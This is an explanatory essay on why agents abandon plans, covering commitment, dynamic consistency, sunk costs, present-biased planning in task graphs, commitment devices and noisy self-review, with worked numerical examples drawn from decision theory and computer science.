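# Why agents abandon their plans, and what commitment does for bounded decision-makers

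## What is it for an agent to hold a plan and to abandon it?

An agent abandons a task when it stops pursuing the task's goal before reaching it. This is sometimes sensible, but people also drop tasks that were worth finishing when nothing around them has changed. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each tried to explain why. They also study the opposite fault, because whatever stops an agent from giving up too early may also keep it at a task for too long. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a robot or computer program.

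Suppose Ana has moved out of a rented flat and her landlord has kept the deposit. She decides to claim it back through the housing office. She plans to collect her receipts and photographs on Saturday, fill in the claim form on Sunday, and hand it in on Monday. Saturday goes as planned. On Sunday she looks at the form, compares a dull afternoon filling it in with a pleasant one, and decides that the money is not worth the trouble. No letter has come, the deposit is the same size, and the form is as long as she expected. A month later she wishes she had finished. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines it as a series of choices that serves the agent's concerns badly even though each choice seemed to serve them well.

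### The terms

Ana's goal, the outcome she is trying to bring about, is to get the deposit back. Her decision to claim it is an intention, which settles the matter for her, guides what she thinks about next, and is not easily reopened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future from the intention with which someone is now acting, and both from doing something intentionally. Ana's decision on Saturday about what to do on Sunday is an intention for the future, the only one of the three that can lapse before the time to act.

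A plan is a structure of such intentions, with the smaller ones (collect the papers, fill in the form) serving the larger. It differs from a recipe, since Ana's neighbour may know exactly how to claim a deposit without planning to do so. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, by the philosopher Bratman and the AI researchers Israel and Pollack, builds this distinction into a design for an artificial agent. The recipes the agent knows are stored in a library among its beliefs, and only what it has adopted counts as a plan.

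Commitment is an agent's disposition to keep an intention and act on it without weighing it again at each step. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone who plans to attend a meeting works out how to get there rather than continuing to ask whether to attend. Reconsideration means reopening that question, and the agent may still decide to carry on as before.

An agent can also abandon a plan without reconsidering it. Ana reopened the question on Sunday, but she could have left the folder on a shelf and never thought of it again. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) discusses cases that Bratman had deliberately set aside, such as a person who simply drops the intention to play bridge that evening when an earthquake strikes, which nobody would call a lapse. Makowski thinks such cases are common wherever the surroundings are unstable, as in travel or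 business, and argues that a theory of planning has to cover them.

It also matters which goal the agent has given up. Makowski imagines a traveller who learns that a tsunami has flooded the part of Japan he meant to visit. He abandons the trip and starts planning one to Singapore, because the trip to Japan was part of a larger intention to see Asia. If an airline strike had forced him onto another carrier, he would have abandoned only his means of getting to Japan.

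### Two senses of "incomplete plan"

People call a plan incomplete when parts of it are still undecided or when someone has stopped carrying it out. Ana's plan was incomplete only in the second sense, because she knew every step but stopped after doing one.

A partial plan is one whose later steps or means the agent has deliberately left open. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but postpones deciding which route to take and which credit card to use. They call this structural partiality. A plan may also be partial in time, as when the same person has scheduled a lecture, the bookstore trip, a meeting and the school run, but has not yet decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. Such gaps are often sensible because an agent cannot foresee how the world will change, so detailed plans for the far future are often wasted work.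 Leaving a step open is not a sign of weak commitment to the plan.

An agent can carry out a very sketchy plan by filling in each step as it comes due, and can abandon a fully detailed one on its second day. But a sketchy plan can also go unexecuted because the agent never fills in the missing details. In March, a person who intends to "see a dentist this spring" but hasn't chosen a date has a partial plan. If they never settle on a date, the plan is still unexecuted in June.

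### What an ideal agent would do

To say what went wrong on Sunday one needs a standard, and the usual one is expected utility. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent in question. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In the orthodox theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it, an agent should prefer the option for which this sum is greatest. The numbers come from the agent's preferences among gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4.

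An agent can find the best plan for a task with several steps by working backwards from the last step. Suppose the deposit is worth 20 to Ana, measured on the same scale as her effort. Doing nothing counts as 0 and stands for the best other use of her time. On Monday she could post the form, which takes 1 unit of effort and gives her a 0.6 chance of success, or hand it in at the counter, which takes 3 and gives her a 0.8 chance, because the clerk will spot a missing paper. Posting is worth 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 and handing it in is worth 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13, so she should hand it in if she gets as far as Monday. Knowing this, she can work out the value of her options on Sunday, and then on Saturday.

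| Stage | Best choice at that stage | Value of everything from there on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Hand the form in (13) rather than post it (11) | 13 |
| Sunday | Fill in the form, at a cost of 5 | 8 |
| Saturday | Collect the papers, at a cost of 4 | 4 |

The claim was worth starting on Saturday, since its value of 4 was greater than 0. By Sunday its value had doubled, because she had already incurred one of the costs. She quit even though she had more reason to continue than she'd had to start.

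The mathematician Richard Bellman gave this method its general form. The obvious way to find the best plan is to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare them, and with ten stages and four choices at each there are already more than a million. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, observed that the agent needs much less: a rule that fixes the present decision, given the present state. Write f_N(p) for the best return obtainable from state p with N stages to go, and T_k(p) for the state that decision k leads to. Then

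f_N(p) = max over k of f_{N−1}(T_k(p))

and where chance intervenes the agent maximises the average of f_{N−1} over the states that might result. In Bellman's version the return depends on the final state alone; costs paid along the way, like Ana's, can go into the description of the state. Behind the equation stands what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decisions were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are themselves optimal for the state those first decisions produced.

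To prove this, suppose that a plan was the best available at the start, but that the agent, having followed it, reaches a state s where another continuation is strictly better than the rest of the plan. At the start, the plan's value was the value of everything except what happens from s onward, plus the probability of reaching s times the value of the rest of the plan from there. Switching to the better continuation at s leaves the first term unchanged and increases the second. A better plan was therefore available at the start, which contradicts the supposition.

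An agent of this kind is what economists call dynamically consistent. Without new information, it still prefers the rest of its plan when it gets there, except when an alternative is equally good. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) requires the agent to follow either the continuation of its earlier strategy or an alternative with the same expected payoff. The ideal agent may therefore abandon its plan if stopping is as good as going on.

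The ideal agent also has little use for commitment. It could discard its plan every day and recalculate it, because a fresh calculation at any stage would return the same answer (ties aside). Its plan also already includes many of the changes that people make in response to news, since a complete policy covers contingencies such as "if the landlord goes bankrupt before I have filled in the form, stop". An agent that stops for this reason has given up its goal but is still following its plan.

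### What the result takes for granted

The proof moved a comparison made at s back to the start, which works only if the agent values the outcomes in the same way at both times. This requirement is demanding when costs and benefits fall on different dates. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who continually re-evaluates a plan for spending a fixed stock will confirm it only if he discounts all future dates at a constant rate, so that 1957 has the same weight relative to 1958 whether he looks from 1956 or from 1957. Present bias, which gives extra weight to costs and benefits in the present, violates that condition.

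The proof also requires the agent's estimates to be coherent, though not necessarily accurate: the probabilities it uses at s must be those it held at the start, conditional on having reached s. This is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Ana breaks the rule if her estimate of the form's length doubles on Sunday because she is tired, but not if it doubles because she has turned the page and found a second part. In the second case she has learned something, even though the form was always that long. Many real cases of quitting are like this, in that the agent has new information although nothing in the world has changed. Accuracy still matters, because a coherent agent with bad estimates may begin tasks that it will later have good reason to drop.

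The proof requires reasoning to take no time or effort. It assumes that the agent has compared every possible continuation before it starts, which no real agent can do. A chess player looks some moves ahead, roughly estimates the value of the positions where the analysis stops, and looks further once the game reaches them. Hammond describes the general procedure as a cycle in which the agent decides, cuts its model down to what is still possible, enriches what remains, and decides again. Such an agent can change course because it has thought of something new, even if nothing has happened outside it. Thinking also takes time, and Bratman and colleagues point out that the world may meanwhile change in ways that undermine the assumptions the agent is reasoning from.

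Finally, the agent must be able to rely on itself to follow through. Collecting papers on Saturday is worth 4 to Ana because she expects to fill in the form on Sunday and hand it in on Monday. If she thinks she will continue only with probability q, Saturday's work is worth 8q − 4, and below q = 1/2 she is better off staying at home. A person who often fails to finish tasks can therefore have a good reason not to start one, or to stop early, even if completing it would be worth the effort. The ideal agent never has this problem, because it knows that it will prefer to continue.

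When an agent drops an optimal plan although it has learned nothing new and no other option is equally good, at least one of these conditions has failed. This holds only if rewards depend on what the agent does, not on what it intends. In some philosophers' puzzles, someone pays the agent for intending an act, whether or not the agent performs it, so a plan worth forming may not be worth carrying out.

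### Justified and mistaken abandonment

An agent has good grounds to stop when the goal has already come about (the landlord pays up unprompted, so the form is now pointless), when the goal has become impossible, or when the remaining benefit no longer justifies the effort and resources still needed. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an agent's commitment to a goal partly by the conditions under which the agent may drop it. These conditions depend on what the agent has reason to believe at the time. If Ana stops because the office's website wrongly states that the deadline has passed, her decision is unlucky but still reasonable.

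An agent is mistaken to abandon a plan when none of these grounds holds, as on Ana's Sunday, when 8 was still available. It is also a mistake to persist when one of them does hold. Strotz says it is not rational to keep following a plan merely because it was optimal when viewed at an earlier date.

The textbook rule for telling the two apart is to ignore sunk costs, which are costs the agent has already incurred and cannot recover. The agent should compare only the benefits and costs still to come. The rule follows from Bellman's equation, in which the best decision depends only on the present state, not on how the agent reached it.

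Most warnings about sunk costs are aimed at people who keep spending on a failing plan, but ignoring sunk costs can also mean finishing a plan that was not worth starting. Suppose that collecting the papers had cost Ana 13 instead of 4. The whole claim would then cost 21 for an expected benefit of 16, and had she known this she would never have begun. It would still be wrong to stop on Sunday, because stopping leaves her with a loss of 13, while finishing leaves her with a loss of 5 on average.

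Past effort does matter to the extent that it has changed what lies ahead. Suppose Ana learns that the landlord is nearly insolvent, and the chance of success falls to 0.3 at the counter and 0.1 by post. If she has only collected the papers, going on is worth 0.3 × 20 − 3 − 5 = −2, and she should stop. If she has already filled in the form, going on is worth 0.3 × 20 − 3 = 3, and she should hand it in. Makowski reports that Bratman calls this the snowball effect: acting on an intention brings its target closer, which makes continuing more sensible. Other people may also be relying on the agent by then, and the harm of letting them down still lies ahead. An overrun can also be evidence about the work that remains. If the papers took three times as long as Ana expected, the form may too, though without the bad news the effort of filling it in would have to exceed 13 before she should give up.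 Some philosophers dispute the rule itself and hold that a past investment can in itself be a reason to go on.

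## How does weighing costs at every step lead an agent to quit halfway?

People rarely give an outcome the same weight at every stage of a task. Next Sunday's chore looks small today and a good deal larger on Sunday morning. Economists usually represent this present bias by quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula they take from David Laibson's work of 1997. The agent counts a cost or benefit of size c in full if it falls now, and as

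βδᵗc

if it falls t periods from now, where β and δ are positive numbers no greater than 1. The factor δ shrinks a value by the same proportion for each further period of waiting, which is the constant rate that Strotz found consistency to require. The factor β comes in only once, between now and everything later. If β is 1/2 and δ is 1, an hour of drudgery today weighs as much as two hours tomorrow, or two hours next month.

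The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, applied this idea to whole tasks, keeping δ at 1 so that only the present bias is at work. They draw a task as a graph whose nodes are stages of progress and whose arrows are the steps leading from one stage to the next. Each step has a cost, and a reward r waits at the goal. Wherever the agent stands, it looks at every path from there to the goal. If the steps on a path cost c₁, c₂, …, c_k, the agent perceives the cost of the path as

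c₁ + β(c₂ + … + c_k)

It picks the path with the smallest perceived cost, takes the first step, and then does the calculation again from its new position. It quits if, on every path,

c₁ + β(c₂ + … + c_k) > βr

The model multiplies the reward by β even on the last step, because the reward arrives only after the work is done. Neither rule includes past costs, so the agent ignores sunk costs, as textbooks advise, but it can still quit halfway through a task worth finishing.

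### A task with two steps

In Kleinberg and Oren's example the first step costs 1, the second costs 4, the reward is 7 and β is 1/2.

| Where the agent stands | Perceived cost of finishing | Perceived reward | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 | 3.5 | Begins |
| Middle | 4 | 3.5 | Quits |

The agent has incurred a cost of 1 and gained nothing. Finishing would have brought the total cost to 5 and left the agent 2 better off. The task did not change, but the agent counted the second step's cost as 2 at the start and as 4 on reaching it, while valuing the reward at 3.5 both times.

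The same arithmetic gives the range of rewards for which this happens. The agent begins if 1 + ½ × 4 is at most r/2, which means r must be at least 6. It finishes if 4 is at most r/2, which means r must be at least 8. If r is at least 6 but less than 8, the agent begins and then quits. If r is between 5 and 6, it never begins, although the reward exceeds the total cost of 5. Raising the reward from 5.5 to 7 therefore harms the agent, because it now loses 1 instead of nothing.

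With the reward fixed at 7, the agent begins if β is at least 1/3 and finishes if β is at least 4/7. A moderately biased agent, with β between these two values, therefore starts and then quits, wasting its effort, while an agent with a very strong bias stays at home and loses nothing.

Some rewards will lead an agent to finish the first of two steps and then quit, but only if the steps' costs, c₁ and c₂, satisfy c₁ < (1 − β)c₂, which means the first step must be much easier than the second. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (Halpern and Saraf, 2023) gives the example of someone who buys a gym membership and gives up when the month of workouts begins. Putting the harder step first would prevent this, but the agent would then need a larger reward to begin. If the steps cost 4 and then 1, the agent never quits halfway, but it won't begin for a reward of less than 9.

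No single β explains why Ana began on Saturday and quit on Sunday. On Saturday she faced an immediate cost of 4, later costs of 8 and an expected benefit of 16, so she would have begun only if β was at least 1/2. On Sunday the immediate cost was 5 and the later cost was 3, so any β above 5/13, or about 0.38, would have kept her going. If collecting the papers had cost her only 1 instead of 4, any β from 1/8 to just under 5/13 would have led her to begin and then quit. With the costs as they were, her bias must have been stronger on Sunday than on Saturday. According to a later version of *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Gravin and colleagues have studied agents whose β changes at random after every step.

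### Agents that foresee their own quitting

The agent in the example is naive: it assumes at every step that it will be free of bias from the next step on. Strotz had already described the alternatives in 1955. A person who repeatedly abandons his plans may not notice, and may go on making new ones. Once he notices, he can bind himself in advance or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Pollak returned to the problem in 1968, and around 2000 the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin drew attention to the contrast between naive agents and sophisticated ones, which have the same bias but predict it correctly. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan modelled sophisticated agents in task graphs in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016). These agents reason backwards from the goal, working out what they will do at each node before choosing the present step.

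Here is how three agents with β = 1/2 fare on the two-step task.

| Agent | What it does | True gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Begins, expecting to finish, and quits in the middle | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Sees that it would quit, and does not begin | 0 |
| Sophisticated and able to bind itself | Pays a fee f, begins and finishes | 2 − f |

The sophisticated agent avoids the wasted step but still misses the gain of 2. At the start, it values finishing the task at 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so it would pay up to 0.5 immediately for an arrangement that forced it to finish. The same bias would make it refuse to pay 1, although paying 1 would leave it better off by 1. It would agree to a fee of up to 1 if the fee were due later.

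Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device, and have tested some in field trials. A device can deter quitting without making it impossible. In the example, a fine of 0.5, charged at the moment of quitting, makes going on no worse than stopping, and the agent never has to pay it. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent could simply act as it had resolved to, without a device, but the sophisticated agent in this model cannot.

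Kleinberg and colleagues show that a sophisticated agent never begins a task and then gives up partway, but a larger reward can deter it from beginning. Suppose, with β still 1/2, that a first step costs 3, after which the agent can finish at once for 3 or wait, at no cost, until finishing costs 5. With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would never finish after waiting, so it would finish promptly. It perceives the whole task as costing 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 against a reward of 4.5, and begins. With a reward of 10, it would be willing to finish late, so it foresees that it will wait. It perceives the task as costing 3 + ½ × 5 = 5.5 against a reward of 5, and does not begin. With a reward of 11, it begins again and finishes late.

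Agents may also be wrong about how biased they are. In the worst case, an agent that underrates its bias does as badly as one that is unaware of it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the economist Stefano DellaVigna's survey of evidence that most people underrate their bias.

### Delay and detours

A biased agent can also reach its goal but incur needless costs along the way. Kleinberg and Oren take their main example from the economist George Akerlof, who had a parcel to send. Sending it was a nuisance, but each day of delay also had a small cost, so he should have sent it at once. Instead, each morning he decided to send it the next day. He finally sent it months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

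Suppose that sending the parcel costs 10, each day's delay costs 1, and β, the weight on later costs, is 1/2. Sending it today costs 10, while waiting a day and sending it tomorrow seems to cost only 1 + ½ × 10 = 6. The comparison is the same every day, so a naive sender keeps waiting until something stops him. After 30 days he has lost 30, three times the cost of sending the parcel, though no single day's decision cost him more than 1. A sophisticated sender would wait nine days at most, because any longer delay would look worse to him than sending the parcel now.

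An agent that foresees its own delays may still delay. In an example that Kleinberg and colleagues adapt from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a report costs 1 to write on Thursday and more on each later day. Suppose it costs 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and the agent doubles the cost of anything it does today. If Friday is the last chance, naive and sophisticated agents both wait on Thursday, because 1.5 is less than 2. If Saturday is also possible, the naive agent waits again on Friday, because 2.25 is less than 3, and writes the report on Saturday at a cost of 2.25. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that it would wait on Friday, so it compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report immediately.

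Delay may also end in abandonment. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) describes a student who has to give a presentation to earn a reward of 6. Her β is 1/3, meaning she counts future costs and rewards at a third of their value, so she perceives the reward as 2. Presenting today costs 3, which is too much. Putting it off costs 1 now and 3 later, which she perceives as a total of 2, so she keeps delaying and incurs a cost of 1 each time. On the last date she can no longer delay, and she gives up because presenting costs 3 and she still perceives the reward as 2.

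In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, an agent keeps its goal but abandons its route. The agent has to reach the goal, so there is no reward to weigh, and β is again 1/2.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Perceived at the start | Perceived after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a and b | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| By c and d | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| By c and e | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

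The agent sets out for c, intending to go on to d. At c it switches to e because that step has a low immediate cost, and its total cost is 26 when it could have been 20. A sophisticated agent would knowingly take the same route, since it perceives the cost as 17 through e and 18 through a. If it could bind itself at the start, it would accept an extra cost of up to 1 to be held to the route through d, which has an actual cost of 24. Commitment holds a biased agent to the plan it prefers when it binds itself, which may not be the best plan.

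### Taking options away

Losing an option can help the biased agent, though it can never help an ideal one. In the last example, removing the step from c to e makes the agent's cost 24, and removing c altogether makes it 20.

A deadline can keep an agent from quitting halfway by limiting how much work she can put off. Kleinberg and Oren imagine a student on a three-week course with two projects to complete. A week has a cost of 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one, and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, and β is 1/2, so she halves future costs and rewards when she weighs them against present ones. At the start, she prefers to take the first week off and do one project in each of the others. After the first week, she puts the cost of that plan at 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 and the cost of leaving both projects to the last week at 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so she puts them off. In the last week, she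 weighs a cost of 9 against a reward discounted to 8, and drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she can't leave both to the last. She does one in each of the last two weeks, as she originally planned, and comes out 7 ahead.

Splitting a step can be as effective as removing one in getting an agent to the goal. In the two-step task, suppose the agent can divide the second step, which takes 4 units of work, into parts of x and 4 − x. After the first step, it perceives the remaining work as x + ½(4 − x), and it continues if this is no more than 3.5. It then finishes the last part if 4 − x is also no more than 3.5. Any x from 0.5 to 3 meets both conditions, with the same total work and reward as before. Halpern and Saraf work out the best split when the step lies on the route with the least total work. With β = 1/2, the first part should be a third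 of the work and the second two thirds. With more parts, each should be harder than the one before. They assume that the designer knows the agent's bias and that stopping and restarting adds no work.

Removing an option the agent never uses can also be a mistake. Suppose the reward is 25 and β is 1/2. A first step costing 5 leads to a fork, where one branch costs 12 and then 2, and the other costs 5 and then 11. At the start, a naive agent plans to take the first branch. It perceives the total cost as 5 + ½ × 14 = 12 and the reward as 12.5, so it begins. At the fork, the first branch seems to cost 13, more than the perceived reward, but the second seems to cost only 10.5. The agent takes the second branch and finishes, 4 better off. Without the first branch, it would have perceived the cost as 13 at the start and never begun. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin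 hoping to become a concert player and gets lasting pleasure from playing as an amateur. They note that a designer could also use such a structure to deceive. A sophisticated agent would foresee that it would not follow the original plan, so it would not start and would miss the gain.

### The worst case

Suppose the cost of sending Akerlof's parcel starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day, with waiting free and β = 1/2. Tomorrow's cost, halved, is always 0.95 of today's, so a naive agent keeps waiting, and sending the parcel after ten days costs more than 600 times as much as sending it on the first day. Under the choice rule, an agent never moves to a position from which the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal is more than 1/β times what it was before the move. That factor can multiply at each step, however, so the ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost can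 grow exponentially with the length of the task. For a sophisticated agent that has to reach the goal, the ratio never exceeds 1/β, however long the task.

The parcel example has a structure like the one Kleinberg and Oren call a fan, a chain of stages that each have their own way to the goal. They proved that any task with an exponentially large cost ratio contains a large fan, once one merges some neighbouring stages and ignores some connections. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) showed that the ratio is at most (1/β)^(k−2) in a task that contains no fan with a chain of k stages, and that some tasks reach this limit. With β = 1/2 and no fan of five stages, the agent's total cost is at most eight times the lowest possible. The practical advice is to break up long runs of chances to put something off, for instance with intermediate deadlines.

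Many ordinary tasks are less risky. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) studies tasks in which the agent has to assemble a set, such as books that together cover a list of subjects. At each step, the agent picks the set with the lowest perceived cost and reads the easiest book in it. If it reads k books, its total cost is at most k times the lowest possible.

Self-knowledge can harm an agent that is collecting benefits rather than incurring costs. Suppose an agent can take a single prize on any of five days, the prize starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a day, and β is 1/2. A naive agent plans to wait for the last day's prize of about 13 but takes 6.9 on the fourth day. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in on the fourth day, so it would rather take the third day's prize than wait. The same reasoning applies to the second day and then the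 first, so it takes 1 on the first day. If someone rules out taking the prize on the fourth day, the sophisticated agent waits and collects 13. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that removing a small share of the options can greatly reduce such losses in any task of this kind.

### Why helping is hard

A general method for deciding which options to remove would help a teacher or manager get a biased agent to finish. But Tang and colleagues proved that even deciding whether some set of removals will get a naive agent to the goal is NP-hard, which means no one knows a method that is fast on every task, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Finding the lowest total of smaller rewards along the route that will get the agent to the goal is also NP-hard. The 2017 version of *Computational Issues in Time-Inconsistent Planning* includes a method whose total is at most 2n times the minimum,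 where n is the number of stages. A designer who counts only the rewards the agent collects may also be tempted to exploit it by placing rewards it will hope for but never reach.

Approximate answers are hard to find too. In *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Albers and Kraft (2016) asked for the smallest final reward that would get the agent to finish if the designer could remove options. They gave a fast method that comes within a factor of 1 + √n of it, and proved that no fast method can guarantee a factor of √n/4 or better unless P = NP, which few expect. A designer who can also raise the cost of steps can get within a factor of 2. When the agent is sophisticated, the removal problem is easy because leaving a single path is always enough, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a fast way to find that path.

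The person who changes the task may not be acting in the agent's interest. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova and colleagues, 2024) considers a principal who wants the agent to go through particular steps. In an example from *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026), an engineer named Bob has β = 1/2 and is promised a reward of 36. Left alone, he takes a shortcut that costs 22 and skips a full evaluation. His team lead blocks the shortcut, so he starts on another low-cost route. Partway along it, she has added a link, costing 1, to the path that includes the evaluation. When he gets there, he sees a cost of 11 for continuing through the link and 12 for the rest of his planned route, so he takes the link. His total cost is 31, for a route he would have refused at the start. The company may well need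 the evaluation, but Bob's own gain falls from 14 to 5. Belova and colleagues found that the general problem of choosing such changes is hard even for tasks with a very simple structure, though there are fast methods when the graph is close to a tree and its paths have few different total costs.

### What the model assumes

Kleinberg and Oren assume β rather than derive it from anything more basic, so their theorems describe what an agent would do if it had that bias. The bias applies to steps, not hours. The agent quits when the second step costs 4 but finishes when the same work is split into two steps of 2. A prediction therefore depends on what the person treats as a single step, which the graph does not specify. The timing of the reward matters just as much. If the reward came with the final effort, the agent in the middle would compare 4 with 7 and finish.

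How an agent breaks ties can greatly change its total cost. Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021), in *Inconsistent Planning*, describe a reviewer for whom writing his reviews costs 6 and each day of distraction costs 3. With β = 1/2, he is indifferent every day between writing and waiting. Depending on how he breaks the tie, he may finish on Monday at a total cost of 6 or on Friday at a total cost of 18. In larger tasks the difference can be exponential.

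The basic agent is naive, and its only bias is present bias. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) adds a second bias, a reluctance to waste what one has already spent. An agent with only present bias won't quit halfway if it foresees that bias. But an agent that has both and foresees only its present bias can run up exponentially large costs and then abandon the task.

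Kleinberg and Oren's agent also knows every stage, every cost and the reward before it begins. If an agent with no present bias learned midway through the two-step task that the second step would cost 8, not 4, it would also quit, and rightly, because the reward is only 7. An observer who saw only that it started and then stopped could not tell it from the biased agent.

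## Can an agent with no bias toward the present still fail to finish?

An agent with no bias toward the present can still abandon a worthwhile task, decline to start it, or put it off forever. This can happen because, unlike the ideal agent, it may have incoherent estimates, be unable to rely on itself to follow through, have preferences that do not fit on a single utility scale, or face a task with no last stage from which to reason backwards.

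### Mistakes at repeated reviews

On Sunday, Ana's claim was worth 8 to her, but she could only estimate this, and her estimates vary with her mood, her memory and what she happens to think of. Suppose her errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 3.9. About one time in fifty, she will estimate that the value of continuing is below zero and stop.

Any fixed risk of wrongly abandoning a task at each review builds up over repeated reviews. If the risk is 2%, for illustration, and the errors are independent, the chance that the agent is still pursuing the task after n reviews is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 90% for 5 reviews and 36% for 50.

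An agent that overestimates the value of tasks as often as it underestimates it will still leave too many good tasks unfinished, because quitting is usually final. If it wrongly continues with a bad task, it will review the task again and probably correct the mistake. With a 2% chance of error at each review, the chance that it is still working on the bad task after two reviews is 1 in 2,500. But if it wrongly quits a good task, it may never reconsider, because it has thrown away the papers, missed the deadline or taken the task off its list.

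An ideal agent would combine Sunday's guess with Saturday's, as the Bayesian rule requires. If Ana averages all her guesses so far, the errors tend to cancel out, and the chance that the average ever falls below zero is less than 3%, however often she looks. She runs the larger risk only if she ignores her earlier guesses each time.

The result also depends on how the errors at different reviews are related. In each row of this table, a single fresh estimate has a 2% chance, on average, of being bad enough to make the agent quit.

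| How the agent errs | Tasks surviving 5 reviews | Tasks surviving 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 36% |
| A 4% risk per review on half its tasks, none on the rest | 91% | 56% |
| The same error at every review of a task | 98% | 98% |
| Independent errors, averaged over all reviews so far | 98% | 98% |

An agent that makes the same error at every review either quits by mistake at the first one or never does. Its losses do not grow with the number of reviews, but neither averaging across reviews nor reconsidering after it quits can help it.

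A constant risk of wrongly stopping is realistic for a long project whose remaining value stays about the same. Ana's risk falls over time because the remaining value of her claim rises at each stage. With the same spread of errors, her risk is about 15% on Saturday, 2% on Sunday and less than 0.1% on Monday.

If the agent can resume at no cost, a mistaken stop may only delay it. If it makes a fresh estimate in every period, whether or not it is working on the task, it will be idle 2% of the time. If it rarely looks at tasks it has dropped, and has only a 10% chance of resuming in any period, it will be idle one sixth of the time in the long run. A deadline can turn either delay into a failure. Reviewing less often reduces the risk of a mistaken stop, but it also makes the agent slower to notice genuine bad news.

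### Doubt about one's own follow-through

An agent that knows it sometimes quits by mistake may decide not to begin. Take a task with ten steps that cost 8 each and a reward of 100 at the end, so that finishing it brings a net gain of 20. Suppose the agent expects a 5% chance of quitting between one step and the next. There are nine such gaps, so its chance of finishing is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. It will certainly do the first step if it begins, the second with probability 0.95, and so on. The value of beginning is

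0.95⁹ × 100 − 8 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) ≈ 63.0 − 64.2 = −1.2

The agent therefore stays at home. These numbers are again illustrative, but even a small chance of quitting at each gap can make a long task not worth starting. Ana needed only an even chance of continuing for her short claim to be worth starting, whereas this agent should not begin if it expects more than about a 4.6% chance of quitting at each gap.

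If someone pushed this agent through the first step, it would want to go on. With nine steps left, continuing is worth 7.2 even after allowing for later quitting, and with eight left it is worth 16.0. An agent that calculated correctly would never quit partway, so the 5% chance of quitting at each step has to come from something else, such as noisy estimates, forgetting or distraction.

The doubt may also be mistaken. If the true chance of quitting is only 1% at each gap, beginning is worth 14.9, and the agent gives that up. Because it never begins, it gets no evidence that it was wrong. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) models an agent who is unsure of her future self-control and can learn about it by spending a period and, in some cases, giving up some utility.

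In the ten-step task, such knowledge can be valuable. Suppose the agent thinks its chance of quitting at each gap is equally likely to be zero or 10%. Beginning is worth 20 in the first case and −13.4 in the second, an average of 3.3. If the agent could learn which case it was in, it would begin only in the first, and could expect 10. A reliable test is therefore worth 6.7 to it. Even without the test, this agent would begin, whereas the agent that was sure its chance of quitting was 5% would not, although the average chance is the same.

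### Plans and single actions

The plan to do all ten steps is worth 20, but taking the first step is worth −1.2. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that conflicts between a plan's value and the value of its actions show that classical decision theory is mistaken. That theory has an agent choose actions one at a time by their expected values. Pollock holds that an agent should choose plans, and that an action is rational because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

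In Pollock's example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads would fit, but carrying them together might damage the springs. Pollock gives no figures, so suppose each delivery is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and overloading the truck causes damage of 5 on average. Carrying both loads together is worth 20 − 1 − 5 = 14, while carrying either one alone is worth 9. An agent that compares only these three actions will overload the truck, although two separate trips would be worth 18.

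A defender of the classical theory could reply that the value of the first trip should include whatever is likely to follow it. If the agent will make the second trip with probability q, setting out with the gold alone is worth 9 + 9q, which exceeds 14 if q is greater than 5/9. This gives the right answer for an agent that can rely on itself to make the second trip. But q is a forecast of the agent's own conduct, and part of a plan's purpose is to settle that conduct. Pollock considers the possibility that an action has no definite value until one specifies its context.

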